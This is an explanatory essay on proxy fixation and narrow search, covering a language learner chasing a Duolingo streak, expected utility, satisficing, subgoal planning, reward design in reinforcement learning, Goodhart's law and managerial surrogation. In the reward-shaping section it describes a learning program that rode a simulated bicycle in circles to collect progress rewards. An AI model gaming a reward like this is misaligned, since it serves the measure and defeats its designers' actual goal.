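# Why agents fixate on proxies for goals and miss alternative strategies

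## Goals, proxies and the options an agent considers

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions to bring something about, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Even agents that know what they want often fail to get it, in two different ways. Some keep judging their options by a stand-in for what they want, such as a score or a target, after it has stopped being a good guide. Others judge soundly but compare only a handful of familiar options, so they never consider a better one. Economists, psychologists, organisation researchers and computer scientists have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

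A language learner can fixate on a proxy and miss a better strategy at the same time. Suppose a woman who wants to talk with her Spanish in-laws installs Duolingo, an app that displays a "streak", the number of consecutive days on which the user has completed a lesson. Duolingo describes the streak as "a tangible, measurable number" that holds people to daily practice, if only for five minutes. After some months she is doing the shortest lesson available just before midnight, and on days when she can't face even that, she relies on a Streak Freeze, which preserves the count for a day without practice. Her streak keeps growing, but her Spanish barely improves. A colleague from Madrid would gladly swap an hour of Spanish for an hour of English every week, but the idea hasn't occurred to her.

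She is invented, but millions of real users could have the same problem (PocketGamer.biz, *More than 10 million Duolingo users have a 365-day streak*, 2026). A writer in the student newspaper Honi Soit admitted that an obsession with the streak had outgrown the love of language. Megan Ellis had kept her streak going for 550 days when she wrote, in Android Authority's *6 reasons it might finally be time to give up...* (2025), that the app no longer seemed to be teaching her what she needed. Two accounts can't establish how common the problem is, and there is some evidence in favour of streaks. Duolingo reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to complete their course, though keen learners would probably be more likely to do both anyway.

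Duolingo partly concedes that its learners lack a conversation partner. In its *shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026), the chief executive calls speaking practice "historically the biggest gap" for learners and lists new features that let them answer most exercises aloud. An earlier letter, *shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026), promised simulated video conversation to about ten times as many people as before.

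### Goals, subgoals and proxies

A *goal* is what the agent wants for its own sake, in this case conversation with the in-laws. Many writers call it a terminal goal or terminal value. A *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, is a state the agent seeks only because it leads to the goal, such as knowing the past tense. A *proxy* is a measurable or more immediate quantity that the agent pursues in place of the goal because the two usually go together.

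The streak is a proxy because it tends to be high when people practise, but the number itself doesn't help anyone speak. Knowing some verbs is a subgoal, a step towards having a conversation. An exam mark, for example, can be both a subgoal for a student who needs it to get a job and a proxy for what the student has learnt.

Whether something is a goal or a proxy depends on the agent. Someone who enjoys a long streak for its own sake has the streak as a goal and isn't mistaken to pursue it. People don't always know which things they want for their own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, discusses this difficulty in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A person may want to ban guns in order to reduce crime, and realize on reflection that they want less crime only for the sake of people's lives and happiness. The wording of a want doesn't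 make the distinction clear, because English uses the same verb for an end, as in "I want to save my sister's life", and a means, as in "I want to give my sister penicillin".

An agent can want something for its own sake without wanting it above everything else. Yudkowsky grants that he would withhold the penicillin if his sister's recovery caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her life would still be a goal, but other things he values would outweigh it. Decision theorists handle this by assigning value to whole outcomes, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" counts as one outcome with a single, very low value.

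### What the expected-utility formula takes as given

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty fits on one line:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

*A* is the set of options. *U(o)*, the utility of outcome *o*, is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. *P(o | a)* is the probability of *o* if the agent takes option *a*. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. The best choice, *a\**, is the option with the highest expected utility.

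In Yudkowsky's example of the sister, survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so by the formula, penicillin is the better choice.

The formula has no step that would reveal a bad *U* or a missing option. If *U* counted doses given instead of lives saved, the formula would recommend penicillin even for a sister with a fatal allergy to it. If the cupboard also held a newer drug with a survival chance of 0.98, but nobody had put it into *A*, the formula would still return penicillin.

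In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon made the same observation about models of choice in general. He noted that such models usually hold fixed the set of alternatives, how alternatives lead to payoffs, and the preferences among payoffs. These, he wrote, are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation".

The mathematics behind expected utility doesn't ensure that an agent pursues the right goal or considers the best option. Gregory Wheeler's entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2024) sets out a 1944 result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about prospects, which are lists of consequences with their probabilities. If an agent can rank any two prospects, has no cycles in its rankings, values no prospect infinitely more than another, and keeps its ranking of two prospects when the same third one is mixed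 into both, then its preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. These conditions require only consistency, so a learner who cares only about her streak can meet them all. The first condition, called completeness, means that the agent can compare any two prospects put before it, but doesn't ensure that the best one is among them.

One reply is to add "look for more options" to *A*. Economists have done this, and the formula then covers the decision to search. But the agent now has to estimate what a search would take and what it would find. Simon objected in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that this requires still more calculation in a situation already too complex to calculate.

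### Chocolate and car keys

Yudkowsky illustrates how an agent should treat its subgoals with the example of a shopper who wants to buy chocolate at a supermarket. The shopper has to drive there, so he must get into his car, which means opening the door, which requires his keys. He puts the keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket, so he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

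His utilities haven't changed, but the probability of getting chocolate if he drives has dropped to zero, so every subgoal in the chain has lost its value. An ideal reasoner, who recomputes the whole sum at each piece of news, would drop those subgoals immediately. Strictly speaking, such a reasoner doesn't need subgoals, because the formula evaluates each action directly by its possible outcomes.

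Subgoals save a planner work. A shopper who wants chocolate may plan to drive to the supermarket. If being in the car leads there regardless of how he got in, he can work out once that being in the car is valuable and then plan towards that. Yudkowsky calls the stored result a "cached value", after the programming practice of storing computed results for reuse. The cached value is valid only while being in the car still leads to the supermarket. Tearing the door off with a steam shovel would also get the shopper into his car, but it wouldn't be a sensible way to get chocolate.

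Real minds store such values because a plan of reasonable length has far too many variants to evaluate each time. But a stored value can persist after the reasons for it no longer apply. Yudkowsky suspects that people don't keep the full history of how something came to matter to them, and a desire whose history is lost feels like any other desire, so it can feel the same even when it no longer serves the original goal.

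In *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky remarks that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. He expects trouble when someone else taught them the method, especially in large organisations, which may end up paying a person for each car door opened because they can measure door openings. He offers no data for this everyday observation, but it fits the difference between the shopper and the language learner. The shopper had built his chain of subgoals himself a few minutes earlier. The learner adopted a measure designed by a company, and may never have asked how it was supposed to get her talking.

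The pizza also matters because an ideal reasoner would have had home delivery in *A* from the start and compared it with the drive. The shopper thinks of delivery only after the drive has failed. Although his criterion is sound throughout, he would have driven if the earthquake had spared the chocolate, even if delivery was the better plan.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

The shopper behaves much as Simon thought most choosers do. In a 1955 paper, Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that living things have. By 1957 he was calling this *bounded rationality*. In his model the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its *aspiration level*, the standard it has set for "good enough". Simon called this *satisficing*. For example, a man selling his house who regards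 $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to see if the next buyer would pay more. The standard rises when good options are easy to find, but when they are scarce it falls, or the agent looks for options it had not thought of. Deciding where to set the standard, and so when to stop looking, is a separate problem.

The same paper distinguishes the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that it "considers". A real agent uses this smaller set, its *option set*, in place of *A*. A satisficer who accepts the first thing that comes to mind may have an option set with one member.

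In his Nobel lecture, Simon lists several procedures that make an impossible decision manageable. Two of them are satisficing, which means looking for a satisfactory choice instead of the best one, and replacing abstract, global goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. Satisficing reduces the number of options an agent considers, and tangible subgoals change the criterion for judging them. Both are sensible ways to cope with limited time and knowledge, which is a reason to expect even intelligent agents to miss alternatives and fixate on proxies.

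### Wrong criterion and narrow search

An agent has a *wrong criterion* when it ranks its options by something that doesn't match how well they serve the goal. *Proxy substitution* is treating a proxy as the goal, even where the two visibly diverge. An agent's search is too *narrow* when it never considers a better option that is available to it. *Fixation* is staying with one strategy in those circumstances.

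An agent can rely on a proxy or a short list of options and still choose the best plan. If the plan that best preserves the streak also best teaches Spanish, the learner loses nothing by focusing on the streak. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate stops looking at other moves and loses nothing either, because the goal is to win and no other move could serve that goal better.

In Milwaukee in 1934–35, Simon observed two officials who knew their options but judged them by the wrong criterion. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the purpose of the programme, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between physical maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much an extra dollar for either would serve that purpose, so each man relied on his own idea of a playground.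 One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children played under adult guidance. The chocolate shopper, by contrast, had the right criterion but considered too few options.

The language learner has both faults, and some made-up numbers show how they combine. Say she can follow one of three plans for a year. Doing the shortest lesson every day gives her a 0.1 chance of being able to hold a conversation at the end, and a 0.95 chance of an unbroken streak. Doing long sessions of hard exercises on most days gives her a 0.2 chance of conversation and a 0.6 chance of keeping the streak. Meeting her colleague for a weekly exchange, and mostly neglecting the app, gives her a 0.6 chance of conversation and a 0.1 chance of keeping the streak.

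| What she judges by | Plans she compares | Plan she picks | Chance of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | The two app plans | Shortest daily lesson | 0.1 |
| Streak | All three | Shortest daily lesson | 0.1 |
| Conversation | The two app plans | Long sessions | 0.2 |
| Conversation | All three | Exchange with colleague | 0.6 |

Telling her about the colleague gains her nothing if she still judges her options by the streak, because a weekly chat is a poor way to preserve one. Reminding her of the goal gains 0.1 if she still thinks only of the app. Doing both gains 0.5, so most of her loss comes from the two faults combined. The split would be different with other numbers. If the conversation practice took place inside the app and counted as a daily lesson, she might choose it even while judging by the streak.

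A narrow search for options and a faulty criterion can look alike from outside, since either way she keeps tapping at her phone. Suggesting an hour with the colleague helps to tell them apart. If she rings him that evening, her search had been too narrow. If she objects that the hour won't count towards the streak, her criterion is at fault as well. She may also be shy, or busy, or not like him much, so her reason for refusing is better evidence than the refusal itself.

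## Why a limited agent works toward proxies at all

Agents with limited time, information and computing power often do better by aiming at something nearer than the goal or easier to check. On any given evening, the language learner can't tell whether a lesson has brought her closer to talking with her in-laws, but she can see at once whether her streak has grown. She wouldn't necessarily do better by ignoring every proxy and judging her progress only by conversation.

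### The cost of planning all the way to the goal

If a planner can take any of *b* actions at each step and the goal is *d* steps away, it has $b^d$ sequences of actions to compare. With ten actions and twelve steps, there are a trillion sequences, and a computer that checked a million every second would need more than eleven days to check them all.

The work shrinks if the planner knows of two places it can pass through on the way, one after four steps and the other after eight. It can treat them as subgoals and plan three short legs instead of one long journey. Each leg has $10^4$ sequences, so the total is 30,000, which the same computer would check in three hundredths of a second. In general, splitting the route into *k* equal segments cuts the number of sequences from $b^d$ to

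$$k\,b^{d/k}$$

While the planner works on the first leg, it judges sequences only by whether they reach the first subgoal, not the goal, so it excludes every route that bypasses the subgoals. Even if a seven-step shortcut bypasses both, the planner will return a twelve-step plan. It could find the shortcut by trying every sequence in order of length, which would take at most about 11 million tries. That is several hundred times the work of planning in three legs, for a saving of five steps, so missing the shortcut may be a reasonable trade-off.

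With more subgoals, planning takes even less computation. With a subgoal after every step, the planner has only 120 actions to check, but somebody must already have worked out the whole route to supply those subgoals. Subgoals are useful when a planner can find them with little computation and reuse them on other journeys.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, worked out how an ideal planner would choose them. They give the example of someone who leaves work to post a letter and has rarely gone straight from the office to the post office. Walking first to the café where she stops every morning may take a little longer, but it can make the route much easier to work out. In their model, a leg from place *s* to subgoal *z* has the value

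$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[-|\pi| - t\,\big]$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of steps in the plan and *t* is the time spent finding it. The best subgoals are those that give the highest total value, averaged over all the journeys the person might have to make. A detour can therefore be worthwhile if it saves enough thought.

To test whether people choose subgoals this way, the researchers analysed answers from 806 participants, who had each learnt one of 30 maps with eight locations. Participants took 60 practice trips, during which they could see only the links from their current location. They then named the location they would use as a subgoal on various journeys. A version of the model that counted search costs predicted their answers better than two rival theories, one in which people divide a map into regions and one in which they look for the most compact description of its best routes.

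A simple rule of thumb predicted the answers even better: favour locations that lie on many of the shortest paths between other locations, a property called betweenness centrality. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use such a rule to approximate the ideal choice. They doubt that participants calculated betweenness exactly, because that requires finding the best route between every pair of locations. The experiment is good evidence that people pick subgoals that make planning easier, but it doesn't show how they find them. Participants who more often declined to name a subgoal also took longer routes, but the correlation was modest, at 0.29, and a poor grasp of the map could explain both.

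### Rewarding something other than the objective

Subgoals save computation, but a proxy can also make up for what an agent can't see or remember. Computer scientists have studied this in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical signal produced by a rule called the *reward function*. The obvious reward function rewards exactly what the designer wants.

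Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a different reward could produce an agent that does better by the designer's own standard. Finding the best such reward is the *optimal reward problem*:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,e \rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

*R* is a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate *r*, an agent *A* learns from and pursues *r* in an environment *e*, drawn from the range *P* of environments it might face. The result is a history *h* of everything the agent saw and did. The designer scores that history by their own objective, *F(h)*, and *r\** is the candidate reward with the highest average score.

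Since *R* includes the objective, the best reward in *R* can't do worse than the objective on average. Whether another reward does better depends on the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested several agents with different limitations, including a simulated bird that hunts worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

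This bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It also treats its current observation as a complete description of the situation, so it doesn't track which corridors it has already checked. The researchers compared a reward only for eating with rewards that combined eating and variety. The variety term was $1 - 1/c$, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This term is zero for an action the bird has just repeated and close to one for an action it hasn't taken for a long time.

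| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Bird with a reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Bird moving at random | 0.0060 | 170 |
| Bird with the best combined reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The best combined reward gave variety a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, and a bird with this reward ate thousands of times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating. The variety term depends on the bird's history, so it supplies some of the memory missing from the bird's model of the world. After visiting one corridor, the bird gets more reward by going somewhere else, which is also where the next worm will be. The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than random movement, probably because a planner with a faulty model can repeat the same useless plan indefinitely, while random movement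 eventually finds food.

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how far ahead it could plan. From some positions, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird with a shorter horizon saw no difference between its options there and moved at random, unless the variety term gave it a reason to explore systematically. At some horizons, a bird with the combined reward ate at least as much as one that looked two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating.

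A proxy can also prepare an agent for a goal it can't yet pursue. Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with two boxes, and in one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. After that, every closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and scored each by how much food the agent ate. The best one made opening a box more attractive to a hungry agent than most other things it could do. An agent with this reward played with the boxes while they were empty, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared.

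Playing with boxes was useful only up to a point. Under some of the other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. The researchers were counting meals, so they could reject those rewards.

### Why animals want food as well as offspring

A similar problem arises in biology. Natural selection favours creatures that leave more surviving descendants, so theorists can treat the number of descendants as a designer's objective, even though selection has no aims. But people want food, warmth and status for their own sake. Food is a goal for the person who enjoys it, even though it is a proxy when judged by its effect on reproduction.

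Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why natural selection would produce a desire for proxies such as food. They found that a creature with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities would leave the most descendants if that were all it cared about. It would eat because it understood that eating helps it survive and reproduce. A creature with a poorer understanding can leave more descendants if it also likes eating.

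In their model, a creature has an opportunity to eat. Its chance of reproducing is *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't, so the true advantage of eating is $\Delta = p - q$. The creature doesn't know these chances and relies on an estimate of the advantage, $\delta$. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a further utility *y*, which represents the creature's taste for food. The creature eats when $y + \delta > 0$. Selection favours the value of *y* that satisfies

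$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

When $\delta = -y$, the creature is undecided. The equation holds when eating and not eating really are equally good on average in those cases. If the creature's estimates get undecided cases right, the best *y* is zero. Otherwise, a taste or distaste for food can correct the mistake.

In one of their examples, the creature knows *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the creature's impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The creature therefore tends to overestimate its chances without the meal. When it thinks the two options are equally good, eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best correction is a taste for food of *y* = 1/3. A creature with no taste for food reproduces 50% of the time, compared with about 52.5% for one with this taste and 55.6%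 for one that knows the true *q*.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust a creature's tastes much more easily than it can improve its beliefs. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can act on the difference, however complicated the link between carrots and health. Evolving a brain born with an understanding of vitamin A would take far more trial and error. They also argue that a taste should compensate only for what the creature fails to understand. A creature that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it does not need a separate desire for courtship.

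In the preliminary paper *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) divide the information differently. Selection can build in the fact that food is beneficial over many generations, but only the individual can find out where food is today. They show that, under certain conditions, a utility function that includes the number of offspring and a separate term for actions such as eating leads the individual to the best choice possible given both kinds of information. In their model, the proxy makes up completely for the individual's ignorance of what evolution has established, whereas in the example above it makes up for less than half of the loss.

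These mathematical models can explain why a taste for food would be useful, but they don't establish how any particular taste evolved. They do give a reason to expect that capable creatures will want things other than descendants, sometimes at the expense of descendants. Rayo and Robson point out that fertility fell when incomes rose in modern times.

### Guidance that leaves the best plan unchanged

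Designers of learning programs often add rewards as hints. A program rewarded only for reaching a distant destination may wander for a long time before it gets any reward. An extra reward for getting closer gives it something to learn from immediately.

Such hints can go badly wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for progress towards the destination but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start.

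Suppose the program earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the destination and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that takes it five metres closer and then five metres back earns five points. The program can repeat this loop indefinitely, but reaching the destination would stop it from earning more points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the original reward *r*:

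$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s'* is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the destination. Without discounting, moving five metres closer would then add five points and moving five metres away would subtract five, so the loop would earn nothing.

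The general argument is short. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the discounted sum of the hints is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right vanishes as *T* grows. What remains depends only on the starting state. All ways of behaving from that state have their totals shifted by the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other change may make a worse way of behaving come out on top, unless the designer knows more about the task.

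The bird's variety term doesn't have this form either. Like the bicycle program, the bird can keep earning reward by going in circles. The term helped the bird because circling the corridors is a good way for a forgetful bird to find worms, whereas riding in circles doesn't bring a bicycle closer to its destination. Potential-based hints are safe without such luck or tuning, but their guarantee applies to the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never learn.

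Potential-based hints may not help much with the learning, either. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) examines a widely used family of methods that adjust a program's behaviour directly in small steps. It proves that these hints leave the average step unchanged and can make individual steps more erratic. For Q-learning, another common method, it cites an earlier proof that such hints are equivalent to changing the program's initial estimates.

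Gupta and colleagues therefore let designers propose hints of any form and test them as the program learns. An inner process trains the program on a mixture of the original reward and the hint. An outer process adjusts the mixture based on how well the resulting behaviour scores on the original reward alone, and it can reduce a misleading hint's weight to zero. Singh's group chose among its 54,000 rewards in a similar way. Both methods require measuring the goal, though not at every step. The language learner could similarly keep her streak for daily motivation and try a short conversation with her in-laws once a month.

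### Fitting the proxy to the agent and its surroundings

A proxy that helps one agent can hinder another in the same place. Correa and colleagues show this with a planner that searches by moving at random until it happens on its target. If *H(s, g)* is the average number of moves it needs to get from *s* to the goal *g*, then for any subgoal *z*

$$H(s,z) + H(z,g) \ge H(s,g)$$

The two sides are equal only if every route from *s* to *g* passes through *z*. Otherwise the subgoal makes a random planner's search longer, because the planner might have reached *g* by chance without visiting *z*. The same midpoint can save a systematic planner a lot of work.

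Giving an agent more ability can also remove the need for a proxy. When the bird that could see the worm planned eight or more steps ahead, rewarding it only for eating produced the best behaviour. Keeping a heavy weight on the variety term might then make it catch fewer worms, by encouraging it to avoid a direct route it had recently used. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random under any reward, so no proxy could help it.

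A change in the environment does less harm when the feature that made the proxy useful is still there. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room where a bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. In each world, the bird's model of the world was wrong in one place, and the best reward discouraged it from going where its predictions had been poor. In the windy world, the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned for the windy world and 0.0335 for a reward given only for eating.

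A taste for food can do harm when meals become less important to survival. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the conflict between inherited appetites and today's abundant food, and we can calculate the harm using their example of the creature that knows *p* exactly. Suppose that its chance of reproducing without the meal rises from 1/3 to 2/3, while its impression of that chance remains pure noise. A creature with no taste for food would now reproduce 66.7% of the time. A creature with the taste of 1/3 that used to help would reproduce only 59.9% of the time, because it eats when it would do better to abstain.

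## How a measure or a subgoal takes the place of the goal

An inherited taste for food can do harm when food becomes plentiful, even if nobody tries to exploit that taste. But when people use a proxy, it often becomes a worse guide to the goal because they start to pursue it. Some know the proxy isn't the goal but pursue it because they are paid for it. Others lose sight of the difference. If the language learner's employer gave her a bonus for every hundred days of her streak, she could do her midnight lessons without any illusions about her Spanish. Nobody pays her, so her attachment to the streak needs another explanation.

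### Paid for the proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the French colonial government in Hanoi, fearing bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for every dead rat in 1902. Deliveries of dead rats rose sharply, but the number of live ones underground didn't seem to fall. When the corpses became a nuisance, officials asked for tails instead and offered all residents one cent per tail. Thousands of tails arrived, but people began to notice tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents were farming rats for the bounty. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population grew rapidly.

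The farmers understood the purpose of the bounty. They lost interest in tails as soon as the money stopped, which suggests they had only ever wanted the money. The officials did want fewer rats, but they couldn't count the live ones and couldn't have traced a fall in numbers to any particular resident.

Pay can distort people's work even when no one commits fraud. In a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Mihnea Moldoveanu imagines a saleswoman who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. If she sells $1 million each quarter, she earns $400,000 for the year. If she gets all her customers to sign in the same quarter, she earns $650,000. The company pays $250,000 more for the same sales, and its revenue becomes more erratic.

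Several disciplines have their own name for this problem. In economics it is *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. For example, a government might notice that some financial quantity rises and falls with the economy, and try to steer the economy by controlling that quantity. Banks and traders then change what they do, and the relationship breaks down. The popular version of the law comes from a 1997 critique of auditing in universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

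*Campbell's law*, proposed by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more officials rely on a numerical indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell applied this to school tests. Scores can be a good guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but a poor one when teachers teach to the test.

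In *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky mentions a survey in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80% of teachers from kindergarten to fifth grade reported spending less than an hour a week on science, and 16% reported spending none. He blames laws that made schools prepare for compulsory tests. He doesn't name the survey or give figures from before those laws, so we can't tell how much the tests affected science teaching.

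Yudkowsky also describes how people who each respond sensibly to their own incentives can together defeat the purpose of a school. Politicians want to impress voters this year, so officials look for progress they can measure this year. Committees compare textbooks by how many subjects they cover, so publishers cram in far more than a teacher can get through. The children have the most to gain from a good textbook, but they don't vote or sit on the committees.

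Economists have mostly treated the problem as one of designing contracts. John and colleagues report that economists' models repeatedly lead to the conclusion that an employer should tie less pay to a measure if workers can raise it without doing what the employer wants. This may help explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists per keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours repeatedly tapping the same key. A fixed wage would have given them no reason to do that, but also less reason to type quickly.

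### Losing sight of the difference

Bureaucracies depend on officials who follow rules reliably, so they reward rule-following with promotions, pay rises and pensions. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that officials can become so attached to the rules that they follow them even when doing so defeats the organisation's purpose. He called this the *displacement of goals*. The rewards help to start the process, but officials who once valued the rules as a means end up valuing them for their own sake, so removing the rewards wouldn't necessarily restore their interest in the original purpose.

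Accounting researchers have studied a similar change in managers. Suppose a hotel chain's strategy is to please its guests, and it measures success by the average score on a guest survey. A manager who pesters happy guests to fill in the survey while neglecting the broken lift is acting as though the score were the strategy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*.

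Choi and colleagues based their prediction on attribute substitution, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick had proposed in 2002. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing. "Has the score gone up?" is much easier to answer than "Are our guests happy?" Choi and colleagues expected managers to surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic objective, and less when it depended on several measures of it. Two experiments supported both predictions. One plausible reason is that several measures sometimes move in different directions. If the survey score rises while repeat bookings fall, the manager has to think about what both numbers are meant to represent.

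A manager whose bonus depends on a measure has a reason to favour it even if he understands its limits. Experiments that don't tie pay to the measure therefore give clearer evidence that managers confuse it with the objective. The accounting study *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The study also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the objective apart.

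*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* looked for evidence of this effort in the brain. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, to compare people's responses to phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Phrases about measures produced more activity in regions that respond more strongly to concrete words, and less in regions that respond more strongly to abstract words. Measures may therefore be easier to think about than strategy because they are more concrete.

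In the same study, greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. The researchers took this as evidence that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. But the correlation doesn't establish that, because people who are more interested in a task may both think about it longer and understand it better. An experiment that made some participants slow down would be a better test.

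Letting managers choose the strategy may also reduce surrogation. The three researchers who named surrogation reported in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers who selected a strategy were less likely to surrogate. They were surprised that they did not detect the same effect from deliberating about the strategy, which is a large part of choosing one. They concluded that involvement in the actual choice appears both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. But because they only failed to detect a benefit from deliberation, their result is weak evidence that there is none.

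Letting people help choose a strategy is meant to help those who have lost sight of the goal. Hanoi's residents farmed rats to collect a bounty of a cent a tail, and letting them help choose the city's plague policy probably wouldn't have stopped them. Using several measures might help both with losing sight of the goal and with deliberate gaming, but a well-informed employee can learn to manipulate several measures too.

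Laboratory results are a better guide to the causes of surrogation than to how common it is in firms. Researchers can isolate the effect of a pay scheme by deciding who gets it, but they can't easily reproduce years in a job. Real managers might surrogate more than participants in a lab because they see the same number every week and may have been promoted because of it, or less because they meet customers and hear about problems the number doesn't reflect. Workplace culture may also matter, and *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) considers it alongside pay.

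Evidence from firms often leaves it unclear why people pursue a measure instead of the goal. John and colleagues cite a large bank that gave branch managers incentives to improve customer satisfaction. The bank was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. Those managers may have come to think that the bank wanted only satisfied customers, or they may just have been working for the bonus.

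### A common account of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that these cases have the same underlying structure as many in biology, and they call them all *proxy failure*. In their model, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The agents needn't make choices or have aims, and can be animal embryos or patterns of brain activity.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
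|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Tails delivered |
| Schooling | Government and funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers and schools | Test scores |
| Opossum birth | Mother | Healthy offspring | Newborns | Speed in reaching a teat |
| Addiction | Brain system that ranks actions | The person's wellbeing | Competing plans and habits | Dopamine signals |

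On this account, there is pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Once rat tails were worth money in Hanoi, people had a reason to look for the easiest way to get them. Killing a rat and handing in its tail served both the goal and the proxy, but cutting off the tail and releasing the rat served only the proxy. Blocking the holes through which rats entered houses might have served the goal, but it would have earned nothing. John and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be more common in more complex systems, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

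The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A company that keeps rewarding useless work may go bankrupt, so competition limits how far its measures can diverge from what it needs. In animals, some signals are so closely tied to health that a sick animal can't fake them. John and colleagues expect the worst failures where the regulator itself faces little pressure, as in some public institutions.

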